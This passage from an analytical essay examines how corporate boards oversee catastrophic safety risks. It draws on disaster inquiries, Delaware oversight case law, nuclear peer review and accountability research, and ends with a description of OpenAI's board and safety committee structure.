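The directors could have done better without understanding ventilation. If one of them had asked to read the risk assessment, the managers would have had to admit that it was still a draft. Asking to see the document behind a reassuring summary is perhaps the easiest form of oversight, and the directors of Commonwealth Bank also failed to do it.

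The directors might also have asked whether anyone disagreed with the ventilation plan. A ventilation consultant and the technical services manager had emailed a senior manager, Peter Whittall, in 2007 to propose a fan at the mine entrance instead. Another engineer said he had raised his concerns with Whittall in person, though Whittall did not remember this. Neither the board nor its safety committee took steps to ensure that managers had properly assessed the plan.

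The U.S. Chemical Safety Board puts more emphasis on directors' expertise. None of Pike's directors had experience of underground coal mining, and when Macondo blew out, BP's safety committee had no independent member with a professional background in offshore drilling. An expert would more easily spot what a board paper leaves out. But the agency only asks whether such a director could have helped prevent either BP disaster, and the example of the fan suggests that curiosity can matter as much as expertise.

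Pike's policies alone would not have alarmed an outside assessor. A lawyer for the bereaved families said its safety systems looked world-class on paper but the company never properly used them, according to the Business Leaders' Health and Safety Forum's *Pike River Lessons for directors and senior leaders* (2013).

### Whether BP's board learned from Texas City

BP received two sets of inquiry findings three years before Macondo, which gives a rare chance to see what its board did with them. In its 2007 report on Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP to appoint an additional non-executive director with expertise in process safety and knowledge of refineries, and to put this person on the board committee that oversaw safety.

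By April 2010 BP had not done this. It had instead hired Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive who had served on the Baker Panel, as an outside adviser to the board for five years. It had also expanded the safety committee's role, set up a senior group to manage operational risk, and created the "Orange Book", which was meant to give the board process safety measures directly. The safety committee received the book's data every quarter. Hiring Wilson suggests that BP took the panel seriously, but he could not vote, and the board was now employing someone who had helped judge it.

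These changes addressed the complaint that directors received too little information about process safety, but they seem to have had less effect lower down in the company. Several measures in the Orange Book, which directors read each quarter, did not appear in the personal goals that BP set its staff. The vice president in charge of drilling at the time of Macondo told investigators that his goals included cutting costs. BP rewarded him for meeting his goals, and he had no equivalent ones for process safety.

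In 2009, the federal workplace safety agency inspected BP's Texas City refinery again and found 439 "willful" violations. These showed that BP had still not made necessary repairs and improvements, though they were not the faults that had caused the explosion. In August 2010, BP agreed to pay a $50.6 million penalty, then the largest in the agency's history.

All this is fairly strong evidence that BP had not fully acted on the findings. It is weaker evidence about the directors, because the public record doesn't show what they asked when they received the Orange Book or whether managers ignored their instructions. Macondo was also an offshore well, so a board could have greatly improved its oversight of refining, as recommended in 2007, and still have missed a danger there.

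BP's later reports to shareholders covered safety in much more detail, and in 2012 the company said it had taken concrete steps to improve safety around the world. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board acknowledged improvements in BP's governance but concluded in 2016 that serious problems still left it vulnerable to another accident like Macondo. The agency also listed four major accidents at BP between 2000 and 2010 and asked whether the company was failing to learn. The list is worrying, but BP ran an unusually large number of dangerous sites, and whether four was too many depends on how many accidents oil companies of similar size had.

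### How knowing the outcome changes a verdict

Everyone who wrote about these boards knew that people had died. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much knowing the outcome affects people's judgment. Participants watched a slide show about a city that could pay staff to tend a bridge through the winter in case of a flood. Some saw a hearing held before the winter and decided whether the city should pay. Others saw a trial held after a flood had caused damage and decided whether the city should have paid. The experts gave the same testimony in both versions.

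Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* reports that 56.9% of people who knew about a flood said the city should have taken a precaution against it, compared with only 24% of those who decided in advance. If the groups were otherwise alike, more than half of the people who faulted the city would have made the same decision in advance.

The researchers also tried to correct the bias by having a judge warn some viewers, at the end of the trial, how hard it is to estimate the chances of something one knows has happened. The warning made no significant difference. An inquiry that sincerely promises to avoid hindsight may therefore still be biased by it. Professional judges are also susceptible to hindsight bias, though perhaps less so than juries.

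Participants who knew about the flood also thought it had been more likely, which is hindsight bias in the strict sense. Outcome bias is slightly different, and means thinking worse of a decision because it turned out badly, even when one knows what the decision-maker knew. Suppose the chemical company's directors postpone some repairs after an engineer puts the risk of an accident at 1 in 10,000. If a tank bursts, someone with hindsight bias will suspect the true risk was much higher, while someone with outcome bias may accept the engineer's figure and still call the directors reckless. The flood experiment can't cleanly separate the two biases, and part of the gap may arise because people judge negligence at a trial but plan at a hearing.

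Investigators can reply that their best findings would hold even if no disaster had followed. Pike's directors accepted the plan for the fan without seeing a finished risk assessment, which would have been poor oversight even if the mine had run safely for thirty years. Before anybody was hurt, the safety committee had broken its own rules by going 13 months without a meeting. At BP, a formal recommendation had already addressed the missing director in 2007. Readers can check from the dates that these events came before the disasters.

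Dated evidence does not entirely remove the problem of hindsight, because investigators still choose which documents to quote. A board may read thousands of pages a year, and the few about the hazard that later caused the disaster will stand out only afterwards. The best protection is evidence that somebody identified the same danger at the time, as Pike's engineers did with the fan. A finding that a board should have asked for a particular figure is harder to defend if nobody inside or outside the company had suggested it.

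Inquiries can also judge boards by standards written after the disaster. Some of the guidance that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites on how senior leaders should oversee process safety dates from 2012, two years after Macondo, so BP's and Transocean's directors could not have read it before the accident. This objection applies less to the agency's criticism of BP's board over Texas City, because British guidance on directors' responsibility for safety already existed.

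### Boards that nobody investigates

Even a perfectly fair inquiry can't show how many other boards behaved the same way without a disaster, because it examines only boards whose companies had one. The three inquiries all describe directors who depended too much on managers for their picture of safety, but this may be a common habit that doesn't cause disasters. If 80% of boards in dangerous industries had the habit and it made no difference to their risk, three disasters picked at random would all involve such boards about half the time.

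Failure to pass safety information up to the board may well be a cause of industrial disasters, since directors can't act on hazards they don't know about. At Pike River, the commission could trace particular facts from the mine to the point where people stopped passing them up. But tracing how one board failed does not show how often that kind of failure ends in an explosion. To use inquiries to predict disasters, an assessor would need to know how common the failure is and how much it raises the risk.

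Norway's offshore safety regulator studied 11 major operators as well as past incidents. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), this work showed that managers' attention to safety and their boards' involvement together make a significant difference in preventing major accidents. However, the passage the CSB quotes relies on experience and gives no accident counts for companies with more and less involved boards.

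The Baker Panel found significant weaknesses in the safety culture of all five refineries it reviewed, including complacency about serious risks, although the explosion that prompted the review happened only at Texas City. The panel warned that a long period without an accident may encourage complacency, and it did not believe that these problems were confined to BP. If it was right, many boards with clean safety records would have looked bad under the same scrutiny.

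## Courts judging oversight from company records

The inquiries into BP and Pike River examined how well directors had overseen safety. When shareholders sue directors after a disaster, American judges usually ask only whether the directors honestly tried to oversee safety. Much of this law comes from Delaware courts, where judges rely heavily on what a company's minutes and board papers record or leave out.

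### The duty of oversight

The duty comes from a case about Caremark, a health-care company whose employees had allegedly broken federal and state laws. Shareholders sued the directors, the two sides settled, and a judge had to decide whether the settlement was fair. In his opinion, *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Allen (1996) reasoned that directors must try in good faith to make sure a reasonable system brings them the information they need. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this view in 2006.

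Directors can breach their duty of oversight in two ways. They can make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting to the board, or they can set one up and then consciously ignore it, including its warnings. In either case, a shareholder who sues must show bad faith. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*, this means the directors knew they were violating their duty and intended to. A director who tries to oversee safety but does it badly has not breached the duty.

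The courts have several reasons for holding directors liable for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith. No director can know everything that happens in a large company, and judges don't think they are better placed than directors to decide how detailed a safety report should be. A lower standard might also discourage capable people from joining boards. Delaware also lets companies shield directors from damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, and its courts treat bad faith as a form of disloyalty.

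Allen called failure of oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win a judgment. Shareholders usually lose before trial, even when the harm was severe. Judges dismissed such claims against directors of Citigroup, which had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages, and of General Motors, whose customers had died. General Motors had a system for reporting risks to its board, and the judge thought the shareholders merely wanted a better one.

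### Blue Bell

Blue Bell, a Texas company that makes almost nothing but ice cream, recalled all its products in April 2015 because of listeria, a dangerous bacterium. Three people died. A shareholder obtained the board's minutes and sued on the company's behalf.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) compares what managers knew with what the minutes recorded. The table shows the shareholder's unproven allegations, because the court had not yet heard the directors' evidence and had to draw all reasonable inferences in the shareholder's favour.

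| Board meeting | What managers already knew | What the minutes recorded |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Five positive listeria tests in 2013 and positive laboratory reports in the previous two weeks | Nothing about listeria |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests that month | Plant operations "discussed briefly", and a good report from the state's environmental regulator |
| September 2014 | Repeated positive tests, ten in the year as a whole | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
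| February 19, 2015 | Texas health officials had also found listeria in Blue Bell samples | Nothing about listeria |
| February 25, 2015 | A limited recall had begun two days earlier | Regulators were looking into the recall |

No committee oversaw food safety, the board had no regular time for discussing it, and nothing required managers to pass safety reports on to the board. The Supreme Court inferred from these facts that the board had made no effort to set up a reporting system for food safety, the subject that mattered most to an ice cream company. It let the case proceed, and the parties settled for $60 million in 2020, so no trial examined whether the directors had discussed listeria without the minutes recording it.

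The directors had replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, outside audits and government inspections, and that managers regularly told the board about operations. Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, answered that the manuals and inspections showed what managers did, not what the board did to stay informed. Managers mention operations at nearly every board meeting, so if that were enough, no board could fail the test.

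A lower court had read the same records and dismissed the case. Its judge saw the managers' reports and the audits as evidence that a system existed, and thought the shareholder was complaining that it had not worked. The two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same board because they disagreed about what counted as a system. Checking whether a system exists therefore takes some judgment, though it is easier than grading the questions a board asks.

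The case also depended on whether friendship could compromise a director's impartiality. A shareholder who wants to sue on the company's behalf must normally ask its board to do so first, unless he can show that asking would be futile because too few directors could decide impartially. Blue Bell's directors held 15 votes between them, so the shareholder had to cast doubt on the impartiality of directors holding eight. The lower court found that he had done so for only seven.

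The courts disagreed about whether W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief, was independent of the chief executive. The chief executive's father had hired Rankin in 1981, and the family had led a campaign that raised more than $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. The lower court thought he was independent partly because he had voted against the chief executive on whether one man should hold the two top posts. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that suing a friend is much harder than voting against him. An index that counts retired executives and dissenting votes would not have captured this distinction.

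### Boeing

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 Delaware's Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the case. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) describes aircraft safety as a "mission critical" risk for Boeing, the term Delaware's Supreme Court had used for food safety at Blue Bell.

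Boeing was far larger than Blue Bell and had much fuller records, but those records showed similar gaps. Before the crashes, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt mainly with financial risks, and the full board did not regularly discuss safety. Managers reported on it when they chose to. According to JD Supra, the shareholders also alleged that the board had wrongly concentrated on rapid production.

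The court allowed the claim on both grounds. It inferred that the board had no system for overseeing aircraft safety before the first crash, and that directors then ignored the warning from that crash. They held their first call about it more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, they decided to delay their own investigation while regulators conducted theirs.

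The second ground comes closer to judging what directors did with information, because by then they plainly had some. But the court again had to accept the shareholders' reasonable inferences. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid, so the directors never had to defend their conduct at trial.

Boeing's board set up a permanent committee on aerospace safety in 2019, after the second crash. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that the plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The following month, experts whose review Congress had required after the crashes reported a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture.

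The committee may have prevented other accidents, and fixing a factory takes longer than forming a committee. But even with the board committee whose absence had counted against Boeing in court, workers could still send out a plane without the panel's bolts. A shareholder suing over the panel could hardly claim that the board had no system for overseeing safety. He would need evidence that directors had received warnings and consciously ignored them, which is much harder to find.

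### How shareholders get the records

Blue Bell's shareholder could describe the board's meetings because Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect a company's books and records. A shareholder must write to the company, state a proper purpose and identify the records he wants. If he wants to investigate wrongdoing, he must show a credible basis for suspecting it, which is much less than proof. If the company refuses, he can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

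Delaware's judges encourage shareholders to inspect company records before suing, since a complaint must contain specific facts and shareholders have few other ways to find them. The procedure gives outsiders a rare look at a board's private papers without waiting for a public inquiry. It can also help directors, because good minutes may persuade a shareholder not to sue, as *Board minutes under the microscope*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, points out. Where minutes are missing or inadequate, a company may have to hand over their "functional equivalent", such as directors' emails and texts.

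In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the company records that shareholders can inspect. The amended law's list of books and records includes the minutes of board and committee meetings and the papers that directors received for them, but not ordinary emails. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. If a company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce an equivalent. Otherwise, shareholders who want records outside the list must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those particular records are essential.

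Companies had complained that inspections were becoming expensive searches through executives' inboxes, and the new list makes the cost more predictable. But emails can contradict minutes, and a company that keeps formal minutes can now usually withhold its emails. A shareholder in the chemical company with the overdue relief valves could obtain the safety committee's papers, including page 180, but probably not an email in which the head of safety told a manager that the directors had no idea how bad the backlog was.

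Shareholders also have to suspect something before they ask for records. They could use Section 220 after a tank bursts, but would struggle to use it to check a board that had given no cause for suspicion.

### Minutes written for a judge

Lawyers drew advice about record-keeping from both decisions. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article says that directors should oversee safety, and that for litigation it may be even more important to document that oversight in a form the company can show to shareholders. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) similarly concluded from Blue Bell that companies should record their boards' deliberations well enough to show that directors met their duty.

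Following this advice can improve oversight. A company secretary who has to record the board's discussion of food safety has a reason to make sure it happens. Once the subject is on the agenda every quarter, managers must either report positive listeria tests or decide to hide them, and hiding them from a scheduled discussion is more obviously dishonest than never mentioning them. A dated record also makes it harder for directors to invent a better story afterwards. Kennedys warns companies never to alter approved minutes, because judges distrust reconstructed ones and may see the drafts.

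The same guide says boards should treat minutes as "litigation exhibits". The minutes should record what information directors considered and that they deliberated before deciding, but not what each person argued. Very detailed minutes can preserve a director's early doubts, which an opponent may later describe as warnings that the board ignored. Skadden likewise notes that companies intentionally leave many of the directors' comments out of formal minutes. *Yet Another Minute About Minutes*, a post on Duane Morris' law blog, suggests that court decisions can help companies write minutes that show directors "fully complying with fiduciary norms".

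Suppose the former refinery manager tells the chemical company's safety committee, "I don't believe the year-end date for the valves, because last year's date slipped too." The other members accept the date anyway. A carefully advised secretary might write: "The committee received management's report on valve inspections. Directors asked questions and, after discussion, noted the plan." These minutes would be accurate, and a judge could see from them that a reporting system existed.

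The secretary has good legal reasons to record the report and leave out the remark. The report helps defeat a claim that the board had no system. If a tank later burst, the remark would help a shareholder argue that the directors had heard a warning and consciously ignored it. But for anyone assessing the board, the remark is the most valuable part of the meeting, because it shows that one director understood the problem and that her colleagues did not follow it up.

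Researchers who count dissent in minutes have the same problem as courts, because the secretary's version leaves out the dissenting remark. A recording would preserve it, but lawyers advise boards not to record meetings, partly because a court could order the company to produce the recording.

### What a ruling can establish

A court can establish whether a board had a system for hearing about a danger. Committee charters, agendas and dated reports are fairly good evidence of this, and a judge can compel a company to produce them. Hindsight is also less likely to bias this judgment than most, because whether a committee existed before an accident is a matter of record. When a court refuses to dismiss a case, as with Blue Bell and Boeing, it decides only that one could reasonably infer from the alleged facts that the board had no such system or didn't respond to a warning. The court can find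 that this actually happened only after a trial, and cases usually settle before then.

A court applying this test does not determine whether the oversight system was effective. Strine wrote that the Supreme Court was not examining the effectiveness of a board-level system after the fact, and it has little legal reason to. If Blue Bell's directors had received a brief, vague report on food safety every quarter, the shareholder would probably have lost, even if just as many customers had died, unless he could show that the directors knew the reports were inadequate.

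The test therefore separates boards that did nothing from all the others. Most boards of large companies have the committees and scheduled reports that a judge would look for, so a clean record in court is weak evidence that a board would notice a problem in time. The chemical company would probably pass because its safety committee receives regular papers. The directors who took two tanks out of service might have more trouble getting a lawsuit dismissed if someone died at their company, because they have no safety committee or regular safety report.

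## Assessing oversight of disasters that have not happened

Courts and inquiries usually examine a board only after people have died. Most companies that could cause a catastrophe have never had one, so a board's clean record is much weaker evidence of good oversight than it seems.

### What ten quiet years show

Suppose a company has a 1% chance of catastrophe each year if its board oversees safety well and a 3% chance if its board oversees it badly (these rates are invented). Its chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is then 90.4% with good oversight (0.99¹⁰) and 73.7% with bad oversight (0.97¹⁰). Ten years without a catastrophe therefore favour good oversight by only about 1.23 to 1. An assessor who initially thought good and bad oversight were equally likely should now be about 55% confident that the oversight is good.

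For someone who starts at even odds that a board's oversight is good, each year without a catastrophe multiplies those odds by about 1.02, so it takes about 147 such years to reach 20 to 1. A single catastrophe in the first year would shift the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of bad oversight, which still leaves a one in four chance that the board is good.

An assessor might instead want to show that the risk is below a certain level. Surgeons face the same problem with a new operation that has not yet harmed anyone. The medical paper *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the "rule of three" for such cases. If none of n patients has suffered the harm, one can be 95% confident that its chance is at most about 3 in n. By this rule, showing that a company's risk of catastrophe is below 1% a year would take about 300 years without one.

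In a decade, thirty similar companies could accumulate 300 company-years without a disaster. But their combined record would describe the average company, and one reckless board could easily go unnoticed among 29 careful ones. Older data also becomes less relevant as companies change their plants, products and directors.

When no disaster has happened, an assessor's other knowledge matters more than the record. Ten years without a disaster rule out only a yearly risk above about 26%, and nobody familiar with chemical plants would seriously estimate a plant's risk at 26%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend starting from an explicit estimate that uses all the available information. They warn that a deliberately cautious upper limit can lead to bad decisions when people rely on it later. For example, a board that treated 26%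 as its real risk might close a safe plant.

### Why frequent events tell more

Boards deal with proposals far more often than with catastrophes. Suppose an active board sends back 20% of management's proposals and a passive one sends back 3%. These rates are invented too, although the second is close to the 3.3% disagreement rate in the Israeli minutes. If a board considers ten proposals and sends none back, the odds favour passivity by about 7 to 1. After sixteen, they exceed 20 to 1. The Israeli boards got through about six items per meeting, so an assessor might need only three meetings to reach those odds.

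The calculation is too simple because it treats every proposal as an independent test, when managers may have changed several of them beforehand to satisfy directors. A board that knows someone is counting can also send proposals back over trivial details, so the assessor has to read what directors objected to. Even a perfect count would show only that a board was passive, not whether passive boards have more catastrophes.

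### Leading indicators and near misses

Oil and chemical companies count smaller failures that may come before an explosion. After the Texas City explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, and the United Steelworkers union jointly lead development of a standard for these indicators, according to the agency's *Status Change Summary*. The agency's slides report that the union left the drafting committee in August 2009 to protest its imbalance. API published the standard in April 2010, the month of the Macondo blowout.

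API's *Recommended Practice 754*, now in its third edition, sorts indicators into four tiers. The table gives examples for the chemical company with the overdue relief valves.

| Tier | What it covers | Example | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Events with actual consequences, such as injuries, costs or large releases | A leak puts an operator in hospital | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | Pressure in a tank rises until the relief valve opens | Internal |
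| 4 | Failures of management systems | Valve inspections are overdue | Internal |

Many near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, belong in the third tier. Suppose there is one catastrophe for every hundred near misses. A company with a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe would then have about one near miss a year, and a company with a 3% risk about three. A year with exactly one near miss would be about 2.5 times as likely at the safer company, which makes it stronger evidence of lower risk than ten years without a catastrophe.

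Near-miss counts are useful only if employees report near misses honestly. A company with three near misses could appear as safe as a company with one by failing to record two. Reports may also rise because workers have begun to trust their managers, so a board that responds to every increase by demanding fewer reports will probably reduce reporting without reducing near misses. Overdue inspections are harder to hide because an assessor can compare the maintenance schedule with the inspection dates on the valves.

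A Chemical Safety Board official described leading indicators as "likely predictors of serious process failures", according to ISHN's *CSB gives petroleum institute a passing grade on safety indicators*. He was explaining the design of the petroleum institute's standard, not reporting a test of whether the indicators predict accidents. Testing that would require comparing third- and fourth-tier figures from many sites with those sites' later accidents. Companies could do this together, but outsiders would struggle because the figures are meant for use inside individual sites.

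The most useful question for an assessor is what directors did when an indicator got worse. If the number of overdue safety inspections rose for three quarters and the board never asked why, its oversight was poor whether or not an accident followed.

### Peer review in the nuclear industry

Nuclear operators also inspect one another. The American industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect plants and review how companies run them. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) does similar work worldwide. WANO's *Peer Review* describes a move, after the Fukushima disaster, towards reviewing plants every four years with a follow-up halfway through.

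WANO also reviews company headquarters. According to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), it must conduct these corporate reviews every six years, and they cover governance, oversight and monitoring, human resources and communications. Every member had had at least one by 2018. WANO's *Performance Objectives Factsheet* (2023) includes a standard on independent oversight, under which senior managers, "up through the board of directors", should get a continuing view of how their plants compare with the rest of the industry. This gives directors a source of information besides the managers who run the plants.

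The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a similar review and publishes the procedure. Under the IAEA's *Corporate OSART Guidelines* (2022), a review of a nuclear company's headquarters goes roughly as follows:

1. The company assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards and sends the results to the reviewers at least a month before they arrive.
2. A team of experienced outsiders, none of them from the host country, spends about two and a half weeks reading documents, interviewing staff and watching meetings. It also visits plants to see whether people there understand and follow headquarters' policies.
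3. The reviewers compare notes every day and agree on their findings as a team.
4. Some of them return 12 to 18 months later and judge whether the company has resolved each problem, made satisfactory progress or made too little.

Reviewers who observe a meeting note how long each item takes, whether the discussion stays focused on safety, and whether everyone has a chance to raise concerns. However, the IAEA's examples of meetings worth observing are mostly executive and management meetings, and none is a board meeting. The company can also ask the IAEA to adjust which subjects the team reviews.

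Britain's nuclear regulator examines directors more directly. *Corporate Governance for Safety* (Stenhoff, 2023) tells the regulator's inspectors to read board papers, check how often safety appears on the agenda, talk to directors and internal safety auditors, and observe a board meeting. The suggested questions include how the board makes sure its safety information is reliable and whether bonuses might tempt people to under-report incidents. Inspectors normally do this at most once every five years, unless something important changes, such as the company's owner.

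The regulator's inspectors may have to leave the meeting when directors turn to other subjects. They could then hear a thoughtful discussion of valve inspections and miss the directors cutting the maintenance budget half an hour later.

Peer reviewers know the nuclear industry well, and operators have good reason to be strict with one another, because an accident at one plant can turn the public against all of them. But the organizations that run the reviews depend on their members. In a letter to a senator, the citizens' group Retire Nine Mile One (1990) expressed concern about INPO's role in regulation and noted that utilities fund it. After Fukushima, WANO's members voted for recommendations that included improving its credibility, partly by changing its peer reviews (WANO, 2015).

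After each plant review, WANO gives the plant a numerical rating of its safety compared with the rest of the industry. The rating is confidential, so outsiders can't check whether low-rated plants later have more trouble. WANO could check, because it also collects data on events and performance at plants worldwide. Finding that low-rated plants do have more trouble would mainly validate the plant ratings. Showing that reviews of headquarters predict anything would require a separate comparison.

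### Simulated emergencies for directors

WANO's nuclear peer reviews now also include observing how licensed operators respond to abnormal conditions (WANO, 2017). An assessor could test directors in a similar way.

At the chemical company, the exercise might begin with the chief executive telling directors that a tank is leaking but under control. The assessor has written down what the head of safety knows, what the plant's log contains and what the neighbours are telling reporters, but directors get each piece only if they ask for it. Two observers separately record when someone first asks about valves on the other tanks, whether directors speak to anyone besides the chief executive, and when they order a shutdown. Comparing their notes would show how reliable their verdicts are, and running the exercise with twenty boards would show what a normal response looks like.

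Simulating a routine meeting would come closer to ordinary oversight. The assessor could give directors 200 pages of papers from a fictional company, with a reassuring summary on page 3 and a serious warning on page 180, and then watch them hold the meeting. The directors of Pike River and Commonwealth Bank made their mistakes in meetings like this, long before any emergency.

As with an observed board meeting, the assessor would learn more from a poor performance than from a good one, especially since directors risk nothing by embarrassing a fictional chief executive. WANO's experience with reactor operators is of little help here because directors, unlike operators, mostly have no detailed procedures to follow. Researchers could test whether the exercise predicts anything by scoring many boards and then measuring how quickly each one dealt with real safety problems over the next two years.

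### Tracing one problem to the board

An assessor can also use the method of disaster investigators before a disaster happens, by following a real problem through the company. The assessor picks a problem from the records of the people who first noticed it, and collects every later document that mentions it to find out whether the problem reached the board and, if so, when and in what form. The assessor then checks what the directors asked and whether anything changed at the plant.

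At the chemical company, an invented trace might look like this:

| Date | Document | Description of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Inspector's log | 41 of 260 relief valves overdue, nine of them on the most toxic tanks |
| March 20 | Plant manager's report | 41 valves overdue, nine on the most toxic tanks |
| April 11 | Head of safety's report to executives | 16% of inspections overdue, with a recovery plan in place |
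| May 9 | Safety committee's papers, page 180 | Inspections "slightly behind schedule" |

Nobody in this chain lied, and the problem reached the committee in under ten weeks. But the reports stopped mentioning the nine dangerous valves in April and the number of overdue inspections in May. An assessor who checked only whether the board had received a report on inspections would have missed both omissions. The trace also shows whom to interview next, starting with the head of safety.

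The assessor should choose the problems, preferably at random, because managers would naturally suggest those they had handled well. Directors don't need to hear about every minor problem, so it is also important to agree which ones are serious enough for the board. This should be done beforehand, because it is easy to claim afterwards that a problem was too small to mention.

Tracing several problems can provide strong evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company with good reporting gets 80% of its serious problems to directors within three months, and one with bad reporting gets 40% to them in that time. If eight out of ten traced problems reach directors in time, the result favours good reporting by about 28 to 1, which is stronger evidence than 147 quiet years could provide for good oversight. However, this is evidence about reporting, and directors may ignore excellent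 reports. Tracing also can't find a danger that nobody in the company has noticed.

### Judging people by their methods or their results

All these methods judge how a board works, because the result that matters most has not happened. Psychologists call this process accountability, which means people must answer for how they make decisions. Under outcome accountability, they answer only for the results.

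Much of the laboratory research favours process accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a review by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, describes the benefits but also points to gaps in the evidence. Most of the experiments lasted a single session, so they couldn't show whether people judged by results eventually learned from those results.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a much longer experiment, in which 1,850 people spent ten months forecasting world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned them to be held accountable for accuracy alone, for process alone, or for both equally.

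Half of the process score came from behaviour that had accompanied accurate forecasts in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and including links in written explanations. The other half came from trained forecasters' ratings of how useful the explanations were. The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and measured the error of each average on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

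| What forecasters answered for | Average error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.277 |
| Accuracy and process | 0.297 |
| Process only | 0.330 |

Forecasters who were held accountable only for accuracy made the most accurate forecasts. However, those who were held accountable for how they made their forecasts were better at sharing what they knew, and their explanations did more to improve other people's forecasts. Directors need this skill too, because a director who understands a technical risk has to convince colleagues who do not.

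The experiment suggests adding frequent, checkable results to a process review. For example, if the chemical company's board orders managers to clear the backlog by June, an assessor can count the overdue valves in July. The experiment does not support judging boards by whether disasters happen, because its forecasters learned how a question had turned out about three times a month on average, while directors may never learn whether they prevented an explosion.

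Process accountability may also work less well for complicated judgments. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability improved judgment when people could add up separate clues, but not when the clues affected one another's meaning. Clues about industrial safety often do affect one another's meaning. An overdue valve may matter little on a water tank, but a great deal on a chlorine tank whose alarm is also broken.

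### Whether process checks reward paperwork

A board can improve its paperwork without improving its oversight. Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued more broadly in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organisation's systems of control instead of its work, and that organisations change themselves to become easier to audit. *Decision making and accountability*, an essay on the website LessWrong, notes that research on public administration also often stresses the drawbacks of process accountability.

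Some of the nuclear checks are open to this objection. If inspectors count how often safety appears on the agenda, a company secretary can easily add it to every agenda. The process score in the forecasting experiment had a similar weakness, since anyone can add more links to an explanation. Directors who spend time satisfying the assessor also have less time to think about the tanks.

Too much attention to process can also make people follow rules that no longer fit the situation. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, distinguish this error from the opposite error, straying too far from the rules. A board could follow its rules too closely by reviewing last year's list of dangers while the company starts using a new and more toxic chemical.

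Defenders of process checks can reply that some are much harder to fake than others. One person can quickly add "directors asked questions" to the minutes. To fake a trace of the valve problem, a company would need the inspector's log, the plant manager's report and the head of safety's emails to agree, and the valves would still be overdue. The IAEA's reviewers similarly compare written procedures with what people do at the plant, and return later to see what has changed. Power's objection is therefore strongest against checks that look only at the board itself.

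An assessor can also make gaming harder by not telling the board exactly what will count. Chang and colleagues explained their general approach to forecasters but not the precise behaviour they were scoring. But directors who don't know the criteria can't easily challenge an unfair verdict or work out what to improve. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and keep only the choice of problems secret until the assessor arrives.

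## What is known about how AI company boards oversee risk

Outsiders know an unusual amount about the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The board fired the chief executive in 2023 and soon reinstated him, some of those involved later testified about it, and two state attorneys general reviewed the company's structure and published their conditions. OpenAI's record can't show how directors at Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI handle risk, and these companies are not all structured the same way. Anthropic, for example, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors.

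Even at OpenAI, much more is known about what the board may do than about what it does.

### A committee that can stop a release

OpenAI has two boards. One runs the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) benefits all of humanity. The other runs OpenAI Group PBC, which builds the models and is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

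OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is responsible for catastrophic risk. When OpenAI created the committee in 2024, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Later that year, OpenAI made the committee independent, without Altman. The new chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members were a technology executive, a retired general and a former general counsel of Sony. Company leaders were to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases.

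The current role of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is based on conditions that OpenAI accepted in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee belongs to the foundation and oversees safety and security in model development and deployment. A contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does in this area. The committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

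The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out another condition, that the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. Few directors work under such a rule. The board of the chemical company with the overdue relief valves, for example, could lawfully weigh the cost of shutting down two tanks against the danger of leaving them running.

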